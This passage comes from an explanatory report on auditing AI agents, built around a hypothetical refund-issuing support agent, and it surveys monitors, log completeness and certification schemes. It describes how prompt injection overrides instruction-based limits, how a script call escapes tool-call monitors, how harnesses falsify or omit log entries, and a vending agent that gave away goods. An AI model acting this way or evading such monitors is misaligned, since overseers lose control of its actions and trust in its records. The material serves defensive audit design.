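But an agent that can refund a deserving customer can also refund an undeserving one. The payment service can block refunds larger than the order price, but it cannot check whether the kettle arrived cracked. Ruling out refunds for undamaged kettles would require removing the refund tool or having a person examine each claim, and either would remove much of the reason for having the agent. AISI faced the same problem, because the connection that let its agents download tools also let them reach strangers. It is now building finer network controls, which should remove many harmful options but not all of them, because a site that offers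 useful software may also let visitors submit malicious code.

A certificate for the surface alone would therefore not cover most of what the support agent does. The claim behind the policy is also too strong. Trials can bound the agent's conduct with ordinary customers if the auditor samples real cases, the versions stay fixed and the agent doesn't respond to signs of a test. They can't provide a comparable bound on its conduct when someone attacks it.

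Whether a loose bound on conduct is acceptable depends on how much damage one failure can do. At a failure rate of 1%, the agent would make about 90 wrongful refunds a quarter. If each reached the £200 cap, the loss would be £18,000. If the payment service also refused to refund more than the order's price, and these refunds averaged £38, the loss would be £3,420, which a busy shop might accept. An attacker could push the failure rate above 1%, but a daily limit would still cap the amount he could take, however persuasive his messages were. A 1% failure rate would be intolerable if each failure deleted the customer table, so the firm should make that action impossible. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) proposes a similar division, with stricter controls for systems that can do more, such as execute code or alter permissions, and lighter controls for low-risk systems.

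For the remaining conduct, the auditor needs a claim specific enough to test. "The agent handles refunds responsibly" is too vague. She could instead test whether version 3, with a named model, fixed instructions and the six listed tools, makes any refund above the price paid in 3,000 replayed complaints. She would draw the complaints at random from last quarter's cases and replay them in a test account. She would take the outcomes from the payment service and count refused attempts to overpay as failures too, since an attempt refused today may succeed after somebody raises a limit. If she found no failures, she could put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, or about nine failures in a quarter's refunds, for customers like last quarter's. She would have to repeat the trials whenever the seller changed the model, the instructions or the tools.

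## Evidence that limits held and actions were recorded

A £200 cap limits what a persuasive attacker can take only if the payment service applies it to every refund. An auditor can judge the agent's conduct from the service's records only if those records are complete. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the limits worked and that the agent's actions were recorded.

### The reference monitor

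*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, set out what an enforced limit requires. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, something must check the attempt against a list of what that program may do. Anderson called this a reference monitor. The checking mechanism must resist tampering, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

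If a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same requirements. Anderson's example is a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. The hardware suspended this check for most of the operating system, even when it was working on a user's behalf. The operating system was therefore part of the monitor. Together with its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify.

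The support agent's £200 limit could sit in several places:

| Where the limit sits | Does it run on every refund? | Can the agent tamper with it? | Can an auditor verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the model's instructions | No, the model may ignore it | Yes, hostile text can override it | No, its effect depends on the whole model |
| The code of `issue_refund` | Only on refunds through that tool | Yes, if it can edit the tool's files | Yes, with access to the code |
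| The payment service | Yes, if every kind of refund request reaches the check | Only with administrator's rights there | Yes, if the provider shows her the check |

The limit in the first row fails for the same reason that prompt injection works, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) adds that careful wording can't protect it. A second AI model acting as the monitor has a similar weakness, because it still has to read text that the agent controls.

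### Complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the name "complete mediation" to the rule that a system must check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If, at noon, the firm withdraws a supervisor's right to approve refunds, a harness that looked up her rights at nine may accept her approvals all afternoon.

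According to *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a monitor that checks every request provides complete mediation only if the agent has no other way to act, so the agent has to run in an isolated environment. *Kairos* (2026) adds that a monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls detects only the actions an agent declares. If the support agent calls `run_script`, such a monitor detects one call, whatever the script then does. *Kairos* instead puts its monitor at the boundary of the isolated environment, where all traffic has to pass.

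Designers can easily overestimate how much of an agent's access their controls cover. The first version of *Governed MCP* (2026), a design for controlling tool calls from inside an operating system, claimed to mediate all 123 paths from the agent to the system. The author later had the system list its reachable paths, found that the design mediated 43 of 59, and withdrew the claim. An auditor who is told that a gateway covers everything should ask for the list of paths and the method used to compile it.

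Even a perfect monitor can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. This remains true with *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing monitor rules, despite the mathematical proofs about its core. If the support agent's only rule is the £200 cap, a correct monitor will approve £200 for a £38 kettle. A monitor can also apply its rules correctly to wrong data. In an example from *Agenra*, a compromised directory supplies the wrong address, which the monitor then uses in its lookup rule.

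### Testing a refusal

An auditor can test the support agent's cap at the payment service in five steps:

1. In an account where no money moves, she creates a £250 order and notes the balance and the list of refunds.
2. She requests a refund of £201 with the agent's payment key, directly from the payment service.
3. She confirms that the service rejects the request because of the cap.
4. She reads the balance and the list of refunds again and confirms that nothing has changed.
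5. She requests £200 on the same order and confirms that the refund goes through.

The order has to cost more than £201, or a rule about order prices might cause the rejection. She sends the request directly because if the harness stopped it, she would learn nothing about the service. The fourth step matters because an error message doesn't prove that no refund was made. A service might pay the customer and then fail while writing its reply, or put the refund in a queue that runs overnight. The £200 refund is a control, because an expired key would also cause a rejection.

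She should repeat the test on every route the key opens, such as bulk refunds and refunds in another currency, and again while the service is restarting. She should also switch off the database that holds the limits, then request £50. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse by default and allow only what somebody has permitted. People soon notice a fault that blocks legitimate work, as with AgentBound's container, but a fault in a system that allows by default can let forbidden actions through for years.

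A daily limit on refunds needs a rule for timeouts. If the payment service stops responding halfway through a refund, the harness can't determine whether the money moved. *Agenra* counts an approved attempt against the limit even if the outcome is unknown. This may block a few legitimate refunds, but it prevents an attacker from using timeouts to get extra ones.

A refusal still shows only that the limit held on one route at one moment. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups hired to break into computer systems. If a team fails, he wrote, the system's security is unknown. The auditor can draw a wider conclusion if she also reads the code that performs the check. A line that rejects any amount above £200 will reject £5,000 as well as £201, provided every refund request reaches it. Anderson's third requirement is useful here because the auditor can read a few lines completely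 but not a few hundred thousand.

The test also can't show whether somebody raised the cap for a busy weekend in March and lowered it afterwards, so she needs records to check that.

### What a record has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on one action. The support agent's log could fail any of them:

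| Condition | Auditor's question | A failure in the support agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It lists a call to `issue_refund` without the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits a refused £201 request that the agent then split in two |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | It has no order price to compare with the refund |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names a payment key that three agents share |
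| Evidence integrity | Can she trust the record? | The agent's operating team can edit it |

If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, the auditor can't decide whether an action complied, even if the log holds many other events. Nian and colleagues call this result "undecidable". They also explain why inspection before deployment can't replace records. A scan of the code and configuration might show that `issue_refund` has no logging, but it can't establish what happens in a later run.

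### Making a claim auditable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* extends this approach from single actions to claims about many actions. Zhao calls a claim auditable when somebody has specified four things before anyone checks it:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and period that the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
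- the rule for reaching a verdict

The method adapts a rule from assurance engagements, in which a professional checks a statement against set criteria. Under the international standard for engagements other than financial audits and reviews, the professional accepts the work only if the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. The statement "Our agent is safe" does not meet these conditions, so the professional would decline the work before examining any logs.

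An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish one violation. To establish a violation that consists of something missing, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each action complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

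### One claim, five states of the evidence

Zhao's teaching case about the document agent uses invented records. In it, the firm states that a person approves every external email. The auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a grant for each such email, which is a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent.

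The new claim is narrower than the firm's statement because it covers only emails with attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. The evidence comes from three systems: the agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
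| A | Only the list of tools and the approval settings | Undecidable, because a configuration contains no emails |
| B | All three logs agree on an email's recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied |
| C | The gateway delivered an email to a press address after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but a complete grant log has no grant for it | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
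| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

Someone who has only a capability map is in State A. Even in State B, the auditor has checked only one email, and the claim is true only if every other delivery in March also matched a grant.

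In State C, the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation. The confirmation shows that somebody using a particular account clicked a button, which is less than P-7 requires. The verdict doesn't establish whether the person at the keyboard wanted to send the email, or who is legally responsible for it.

State D is different because the server may have issued a grant before its log disappeared in a storage migration. The missing record doesn't establish a violation, but the lost log is itself a finding. In State E, the agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, somebody may have deleted the entry and signed the log again, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could rule out some of these explanations.

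### The same-records lemma

Zhao proves that some gaps in the evidence make support impossible. Call one possible history of March, with all its records, a world. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one. Now take two worlds:

1. The records that the rule reads are identical in both worlds.
2. The claim is true in the first world and false in the second.
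3. The rule sees only the records, so it returns the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the second world, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
5. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" in both.

For the support agent, the first world might contain 3,000 refunds in March, none above the price paid. The second contains the same refunds plus a £200 refund for the £38 kettle, but the harness left that refund out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log sees the same 3,000 entries in both worlds.

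The lemma leads to three conditions. The first is that any violation must change at least one independent record, meaning one outside the audited party's control. Otherwise, no sound rule can return "supported". The payment service's books would distinguish the two worlds, because they would show the extra refund in only one. The auditor should compare the books and the log in both directions, since an entry that appears only in the log also needs an explanation.

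The second condition is that, where the policy requires approval, an independent record links the approval to the action's arguments. Suppose the authorization server records that a supervisor approved a refund on order 4417 but does not record the amount she approved. If the agent then paid £180, the record would be the same whether she had approved £180 or only £38.

The third condition is completeness, which Zhao separates from integrity. A hash chain protects integrity because each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so a later change to an entry breaks the chain. Whoever controls the log can still rebuild the whole chain, unless another party holds a copy of an earlier hash. A signature shows who vouched for the entries. None of these measures reveals an action that never entered the log. Nian and colleagues rate evidence integrity on a scale that runs from no protection through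 append-only and hash-chained logs to signed ones. A log at the top level could still omit the £200 refund.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. A single refund above the price would contradict the claim about March, but supporting that claim requires evidence about every refund.

### The assumptions behind the proof

In Zhao's model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its records but never invents any. An independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records. The model also assumes that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's owner.

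These assumptions are strong, since harnesses can record things that never happened, payment services have outages, and people share passwords. The impossibility results still hold if the assumptions are relaxed, because relaxing one only adds possible worlds, and a rule that couldn't safely return "supported" before still can't when there are more ways for the claim to be false. Verdicts of "contradicted" depend more on the assumptions. In State C, the agent's own entry establishes that the agent, and not a colleague using its account, sent the email. If harnesses sometimes invent entries, the auditor needs better evidence of the sender.

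The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Zhao did not test the method. A researcher could test it by planting known violations in complete records, deleting some fields and logs, and counting how often auditors reached the right verdict. Without such a test, nobody knows how long the method takes or how often careful people would disagree about whether a log is complete.

### A log written outside the harness

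*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence for the third condition. In the experiment, a coding harness protected its own log with a hash chain and was made to falsify that log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a log kept by a process outside the harness exposed every fault.

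The first result was predictable because the harness computed the chain over whatever it had written. The second test was easy because the researchers knew in advance what was false. Their harder tests are more informative. For these, the researchers fixed their rules for comparing the two logs, then collected 84 new runs and altered 66 of the records. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. Its check for added text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

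On an earlier set, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations. With the exceptions the team had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals. Most of these false alarms had one cause, and the team then extended the exceptions to cover it.

The outside log also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and requested a single call. It recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, tool calls were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs, although each record looked complete.

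Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered, so it is a poor substitute for a second log. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judged by the majority view of three people per record, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

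Dai and colleagues recorded both the traffic between the harness and the model and the harness's actions on the computer. One experiment showed why they needed both. They changed failed test results to passes before the results reached the model or the harness's log, so the traffic record also showed passes. The computer's own record of how each test ended exposed all 11 cases. For the support agent, the equivalent record is the payment service's books. If the harness pays £200 but reports £38 to the model, even a perfect transcript of the model's conversation will show £38, while the books will show £200.

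The experiments covered five coding harnesses on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to a support desk. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. An AI model assessed the frameworks from their source code, and a second model also found none. A buyer should therefore assume that a supplier's log comes from the harness alone until the supplier shows otherwise.

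### Signed logs and individual approvals

Many suppliers offer signed, tamper-evident logs as an audit trail. These logs are useful because they make later changes detectable, but the signature matters less than who wrote the entries. A signature on the harness's own log shows that the entries haven't changed since they were signed, not that they were accurate or complete when written. A list of refunds recorded and signed by the payment service gives the auditor an independent record.

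Added delay is a weak reason to avoid recording actions at a separate checkpoint. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. However, Aegis sits between the model's tool call and its execution, so by the argument in *Kairos* it would record a call to `run_script` but not everything the script did.

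Another proposal is for a person to approve every action, which for the support agent would mean approving about 100 refunds a day and the emails sent with most of them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests tire people and lead them to consent superficially, out of habit. They recommend asking for approval before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse, and point out that a request made after the payment comes too late. Zhao adds that a person can approve a batch without making the claim harder to check. A supervisor could approve a list of twenty refunds, each with its order number and amount, and the authorization server would record the list.

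Approving each action separately also doesn't solve the problem of evidence. In State C, a person may well have approved that specific email, but the only record of the approval came from the agent's interface. Even an independent log can't establish that a supervisor read what she approved.

A buyer will rarely find these details in public documents. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public sources on agents, chosen for their detail. Of these, 40 made clear how the agent reached its tools, and 37 made clear what traces it left. Only six made clear at what point somebody could intervene, and only four made clear whether whoever checked the result was independent of the agent.

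### Two claims about the support agent

The seller of the support agent might say that it never overpays and that a supervisor approves large refunds. In auditable form, the claims could look like this:

| Element | Overpayment | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Refund policy, version 4: refunds on an order never total more than the price paid | Refund policy, version 4: a signed-in supervisor approves the order and amount before any refund above £100 |
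| Actions and period | Every refund made with the agent's payment key, 1–31 March | Every refund above £100 made with that key, 1–31 March |
| Records and writers | Refund list (payment service); prices paid (order system) | Refund list (payment service); approvals (authorization server) |
| Contradicted if | One order's refunds exceed its price | One refund has no matching approval in a complete log |
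| Supported if | The refund list is complete and every order passes | Both lists are complete and every refund has an earlier, matching approval |
| Not settled | Whether the kettle was cracked | Whether the supervisor read the request |

The overpayment policy limits the total refunded because two refunds of £30 on the £38 kettle would each be below the price but together exceed it. Both claims identify the agent by its payment key, which works only if no person or other agent uses that key. Otherwise the auditor has the problem of State E.

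She should also get the refund list directly from the payment provider, because the seller can remove a row if it exports the list to a spreadsheet first. Dai and colleagues made a similar check by retrieving the AI provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the outside log exactly.

### Logging rules and drafts

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, the duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The duty would probably apply to the support agent only if the firm used the agent in decisions such as whether to grant credit. Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, or who should write them. A harness that logs its own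 actions might satisfy the duty without making it possible to confirm or refute any claim about those actions.

Several standards bodies are working on more detailed documents. Zhao gives their status as of September 2026:

| Document | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AI 300-1, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | First public draft, July 2026 | Public documentation of datasets and models |
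| NIST AI 200-2 | First public draft, August 2026 | Evaluation of AI systems |
| AI Identity Management System (AIMS), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Working-group draft, September 2026 | Identity, authorisation and audit records for agents |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, since 28 August 2026 | Logging by AI systems |
| prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies | Under approval | Logging |

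AIMS is the most relevant to the support agent. It requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to include at least seven fields. It also states that a confirmation in an agent's interface is not an authorisation by itself, which is the distinction that decides State C. But the required fields include the action requested and not its arguments, so a log that recorded "refund requested" without the order or the amount could meet the minimum. Such a log would not help to check either claim about refunds. OWASP's list of risks for agents does recommend that firms log such arguments.

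The requirements in AIMS apply only to software that implements it and create no legal duty. The draft is also changing quickly. In April 2026, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) described it as an individual's submission with unfinished security sections. By September, an IETF working group had taken it up.

NIST's AI 300-1 leaves documentation of whole systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval step or a refund limit. Zhao would like the standards to add such fields, tie each approval to the exact arguments it covers, and have every deployment name a second writer to record each kind of consequential action. The second record should hold only the fields needed for the verdict, because a full copy of the support agent's traffic would include all of its customers' complaints.

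In the meantime, a buyer can put these terms in the contract. For the support agent, the contract could give an auditor direct access to the payment provider's refund list and the authorization server's approvals, and require the firm to keep both for at least a year. If the contract requires only "tamper-proof logs", the firm can meet it with logs the harness wrote about its own actions.

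## What present certification and audit schemes examine

A buyer who can't send in her own auditor may have to rely on a certificate the seller holds. The seller of the support agent might offer one under ISO/IEC 42001, STAR for AI or AIUC-1. For each, the buyer needs to know what the certificate covers, which requirements apply, what evidence the certifier examined and how long the certificate is valid. She also needs to know whether anyone compared the list of six tools with the running agent.

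### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI. According to Nexurion, a compliance vendor, the standard's main annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A firm defines the scope of its system, declares which controls apply, and operates the system for a period. Auditors from a certification body then sample evidence that it works. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller surveillance audits in between.

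A seller could exclude the team that builds the support agent from the certificate's scope and still advertise the certificate, so the buyer should read the scope statement first.

The standard does not specifically require a list of the tools an agent can call. One control calls for firms to document an AI system's "tooling resources", but its guidance mostly covers what people use to build and evaluate models. A careful firm might include the agent's six tools in this document, and an auditor might sample it, but the standard doesn't require anyone to test the list against the running agent.

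Suppose an engineer connects `run_script` to the support agent without following the firm's change procedure, so nobody records the change. An auditor who randomly samples five of the 40 changes recorded that year has a one in eight chance of examining any particular one, but no chance of finding `run_script` this way.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) calls ISO/IEC 42001 the existing regime closest to certifiability. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, like any management-system certificate, does not cover the behaviour of a particular agent.

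### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit, runs STAR for AI. The scheme's requirements come from the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security and governance controls, and its results appear in a public registry.

At Level 1, a seller fills in a questionnaire about how its AI service implements the controls, without a third-party audit. The seller can also earn a "Valid-AI-ted" badge if an automated system validates the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists "STAR for AI Level 1 certification" among the results of this automated validation. In the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 17000, that certification is closer to a seller's own declaration, because no independent party has examined the service. Software that reads only the answers may catch an incomplete one, but it cannot detect a tool that the seller forgot to mention.

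Level 2 has changed since its launch in November 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* lists three original components: an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. None of these required an auditor to check the answers about AI controls. In March 2026, the Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* set rules for certification bodies that assess a firm against the matrix as part of an audit under ISO/IEC 42001 or ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security. Its *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) treats this assessment as an extension of the ISO audit's scope.

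A firm can now reach Level 2 of CSA STAR for AI without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co, lists the certificate as a requirement. A buyer who sees a Level 2 badge should ask when the seller earned it and by which route. CSA's overview of the programme mentions neither a tool inventory nor a period of validity. The validity of Level 2 probably follows the cycle of the ISO audit it extends.

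### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and risks to society. AIUC described the certification process in *Response to Consultation*, which it submitted in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Accredited outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results.

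AIUC's own illustration is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. Its controls would apply to the support agent roughly as follows:

| Control | Evidence | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Configuration that authorises and validates tool calls | The harness allows six tools and checks their arguments |
| D003.2 | Limits on rates or transactions | The £200 cap and any daily limit |
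| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | A log of refund requests and emails |
| D003.4, supplemental | Human approval for sensitive actions | A supervisor's approval of large refunds, if the seller selects this control |
| D004.1 | An assessment of tool calls | Attempts to make forbidden refunds or read restricted data |

The last control improves on a questionnaire because someone tries to make the agent do what it shouldn't. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, a copy of the text from before the July 2026 release, describes this testing as mandatory at least every three months.

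AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that guidance on agents could cover agent and tool inventories. In AIUC's own standard, the closest thing to an inventory is the tool configuration under D003.1, and system documentation is optional. An auditor who inspects that configuration sees which tools the harness allows, but may miss ways the agent can act outside it, such as through a warehouse worker who redirects parcels whenever a request comes from the support mailbox.

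The auditors describe their work differently. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says an auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before certification. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an assessment of the organisation's governance, policies, processes and operational controls. These descriptions may be compatible, but both firms sell the audits, so a buyer should ask for a list of what the auditor examined. The number of prompts alone is weak evidence of how well an agent resists attack, since attackers adapt.

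Two AIUC-1 certificates can also be based on different controls. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a vendor's listing for a support service, reports 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. It describes a schedule of technical testing at least once a quarter and a yearly review of operational controls.

The bodies also differ on what the result means. BSI tells clients that certification helps them show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment". AIUC writes that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. It also says that provider-level certificates alone do not show that a particular use is properly configured in the buyer's environment.

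AIUC is right to be cautious about generalizing from one setting to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two trials of an agent that ran an office vending machine. At Anthropic's offices, an improved version performed much better than its predecessor. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two offices are a small sample, but a certifier who had tested the agent only at Anthropic would have had little warning of these failures.

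The three schemes compare like this:

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the result cover? | An organisation's AI management system | An AI service's controls, with a management-system audit at Level 2 | An identified agentic system |
| Which requirements? | The standard's clauses and applicable controls | The AI Controls Matrix | Mandatory controls and any optional ones the seller selects |
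| What evidence? | Sampled documents and practice | The seller's answers at Level 1; an outside audit at Level 2 | Control evidence and technical tests |
| How long? | Normally three years, with surveillance | No period in CSA's overview | Yearly review, quarterly tests |
| Does it test a tool inventory? | No specific test | None in CSA's overview | It tests tool calls, which may reveal some errors in the list |

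### Auditor access and independence

AIUC writes the standard, runs the recurring tests and decides whether to issue the certificate. Outside auditors check its judgement, but the company gains when more sellers adopt the standard. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance and asks for transparency about conflicts of interest. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". For instance, if every certifier used the same set of hostile emails, one kind of attack missing from the set could defeat every certified support agent.

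An independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if she sees too little. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access lets her examine the model's internals, such as its weights and activations. Outside-the-box access gives her information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including code, documentation and internal test results.

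Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can miss failures that no test input triggers, and reveal little about why a failure occurred. White-box methods can search for harmful inputs more efficiently, because the auditor can calculate how small changes to the input affect the model. Developers worry about leaks, but they point out that an auditor can run these methods through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises without taking a copy of the model.

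The access an auditor needs depends on the claim she is checking. To check the £200 cap on the support agent, she needs the payment service's code and settings, and the model's weights would add almost nothing. To judge whether a rare hostile email could make the model propose a wrongful refund, white-box access could help her a great deal. The seller may be unable to provide that access, since another company often owns the model. In that case, the auditor should limit her conclusion to what she could test.

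AIUC advises auditors to rely on records of tool calls, permissions, approvals and results rather than on a model's displayed reasoning, which can look like inside access but may not reflect the steps the model took. If the support agent writes "I checked the order price before refunding", the auditor should look for the database query.

Several proposals would tell buyers how strong an audit's evidence is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns companies that develop the most advanced models, defines four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels giving greater confidence in the findings. It recommends the first level as a baseline for these developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced among them. The levels concern a developer's safety and security practices, so a high level would not establish that a shop had configured its support agent properly.

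Hsu and colleagues propose levels for a single deployed agent. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a document that states how autonomously the agent acts, in what setting, which kinds of action it may and may not take, and what controls contain it. They designed it for finance, but the structure would suit the support agent. The tool catalogue is part of the deployment's identity. They recommend close scrutiny if an institution can't produce a list of an agent's tools when asked, whatever else it claims.

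The same profile can rest on three grades of evidence:

| Level | Who does what | What the support agent's seller could claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Asserted | The institution compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs a test | "We believe the payment service rejects refunds above £200" |
| 2, Validated | The institution tests the agent in its own environment | "We requested £201 and the service refused" |
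| 3, Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the tests there | "An outside assessor requested £201 and the service refused" |

Each of the four parts of a profile gets its own level, and the headline level is the lowest of them. Suppose outsiders have verified the support agent's permitted actions, the seller has tested its setting and controls, and the statement about its autonomy rests on documents alone. The headline level is

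min(3, 2, 2, 1) = 1.

This rule stops a seller from using one well-tested part to advertise the rest. The buyer can still see all four levels.

The proposal also includes a way to test whether supervisors review the requests they approve, which a log of clicks can't show. The firm plants incorrect requests, such as a £180 refund for the £38 kettle, and measures how many the supervisor catches. It blocks these payments even if she approves them. An assessor would also look at how long approvals take and how often supervisors edit or reject requests. If supervisors approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. They acknowledge that the thresholds need testing in practice and that firms could misuse the results to punish staff.

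The paper is a working draft from September 2026, and the next step is to compile profiles for real deployments. Nobody has yet settled who would qualify as an independent assessor. Profiles don't cover cybersecurity, so a buyer worried about theft of the customer database would need separate evidence.

### Conformity assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but the provider often carries it out itself. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, require only an internal procedure with no outside certifier. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, then signs a declaration that the system complies.

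Biometric systems are an exception within Annex III. Their providers may use the internal procedure only if they have applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they need a notified body. AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure for the product, which may also require a notified body. Certificates from notified bodies are valid for at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems.

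A support agent that only handles orders would probably need no conformity assessment under the EU AI Act. If the firm also used it in credit decisions, the Act would require one, but the seller could carry it out without an outside assessor. A buyer who hears that an agent has "passed its EU conformity assessment" should therefore ask who carried it out.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems, including logging, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a missing high-risk assessment shows little about whether a seller is careful.

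An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns an organisation, so it does not show that a particular system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Providers have to show this because the Act is part of the EU's product-safety law, as Nannini and colleagues explain. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, but the European standards bodies are writing a separate standard for that, prEN 18286. Even a provider that fully follows this standard must still meet the requirements for the system itself, including those on accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight.

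That separate standard had completed its public enquiry by January 2026, but the other main drafts had not. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026. Nannini and colleagues also found that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. An assessor would therefore have had to work largely from the Act's general requirements.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Suppose the support agent stores notes from each case and uses them in later ones. If its credit decisions shift over six months and the firm can't tell which notes caused the shift, the evidence from the original assessment may no longer describe the system in use. Versioned snapshots would make such a change easier to trace.

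### Federal rules and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court, and the Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. Even if a model developer kept every promise, its auditor would have no reason to examine a support agent that another firm had built on the model.

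American bank supervisors have long issued guidance on managing the risks of models. According to Hsu and colleagues, the federal banking agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from that guidance in April 2026 and directed banks to their broader risk-management practices. Mike Hsu, who formerly led one of those agencies, and his colleagues argue that this has left a vacuum in what supervisors expect, which their profile is partly an attempt to fill.

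### When a result lapses

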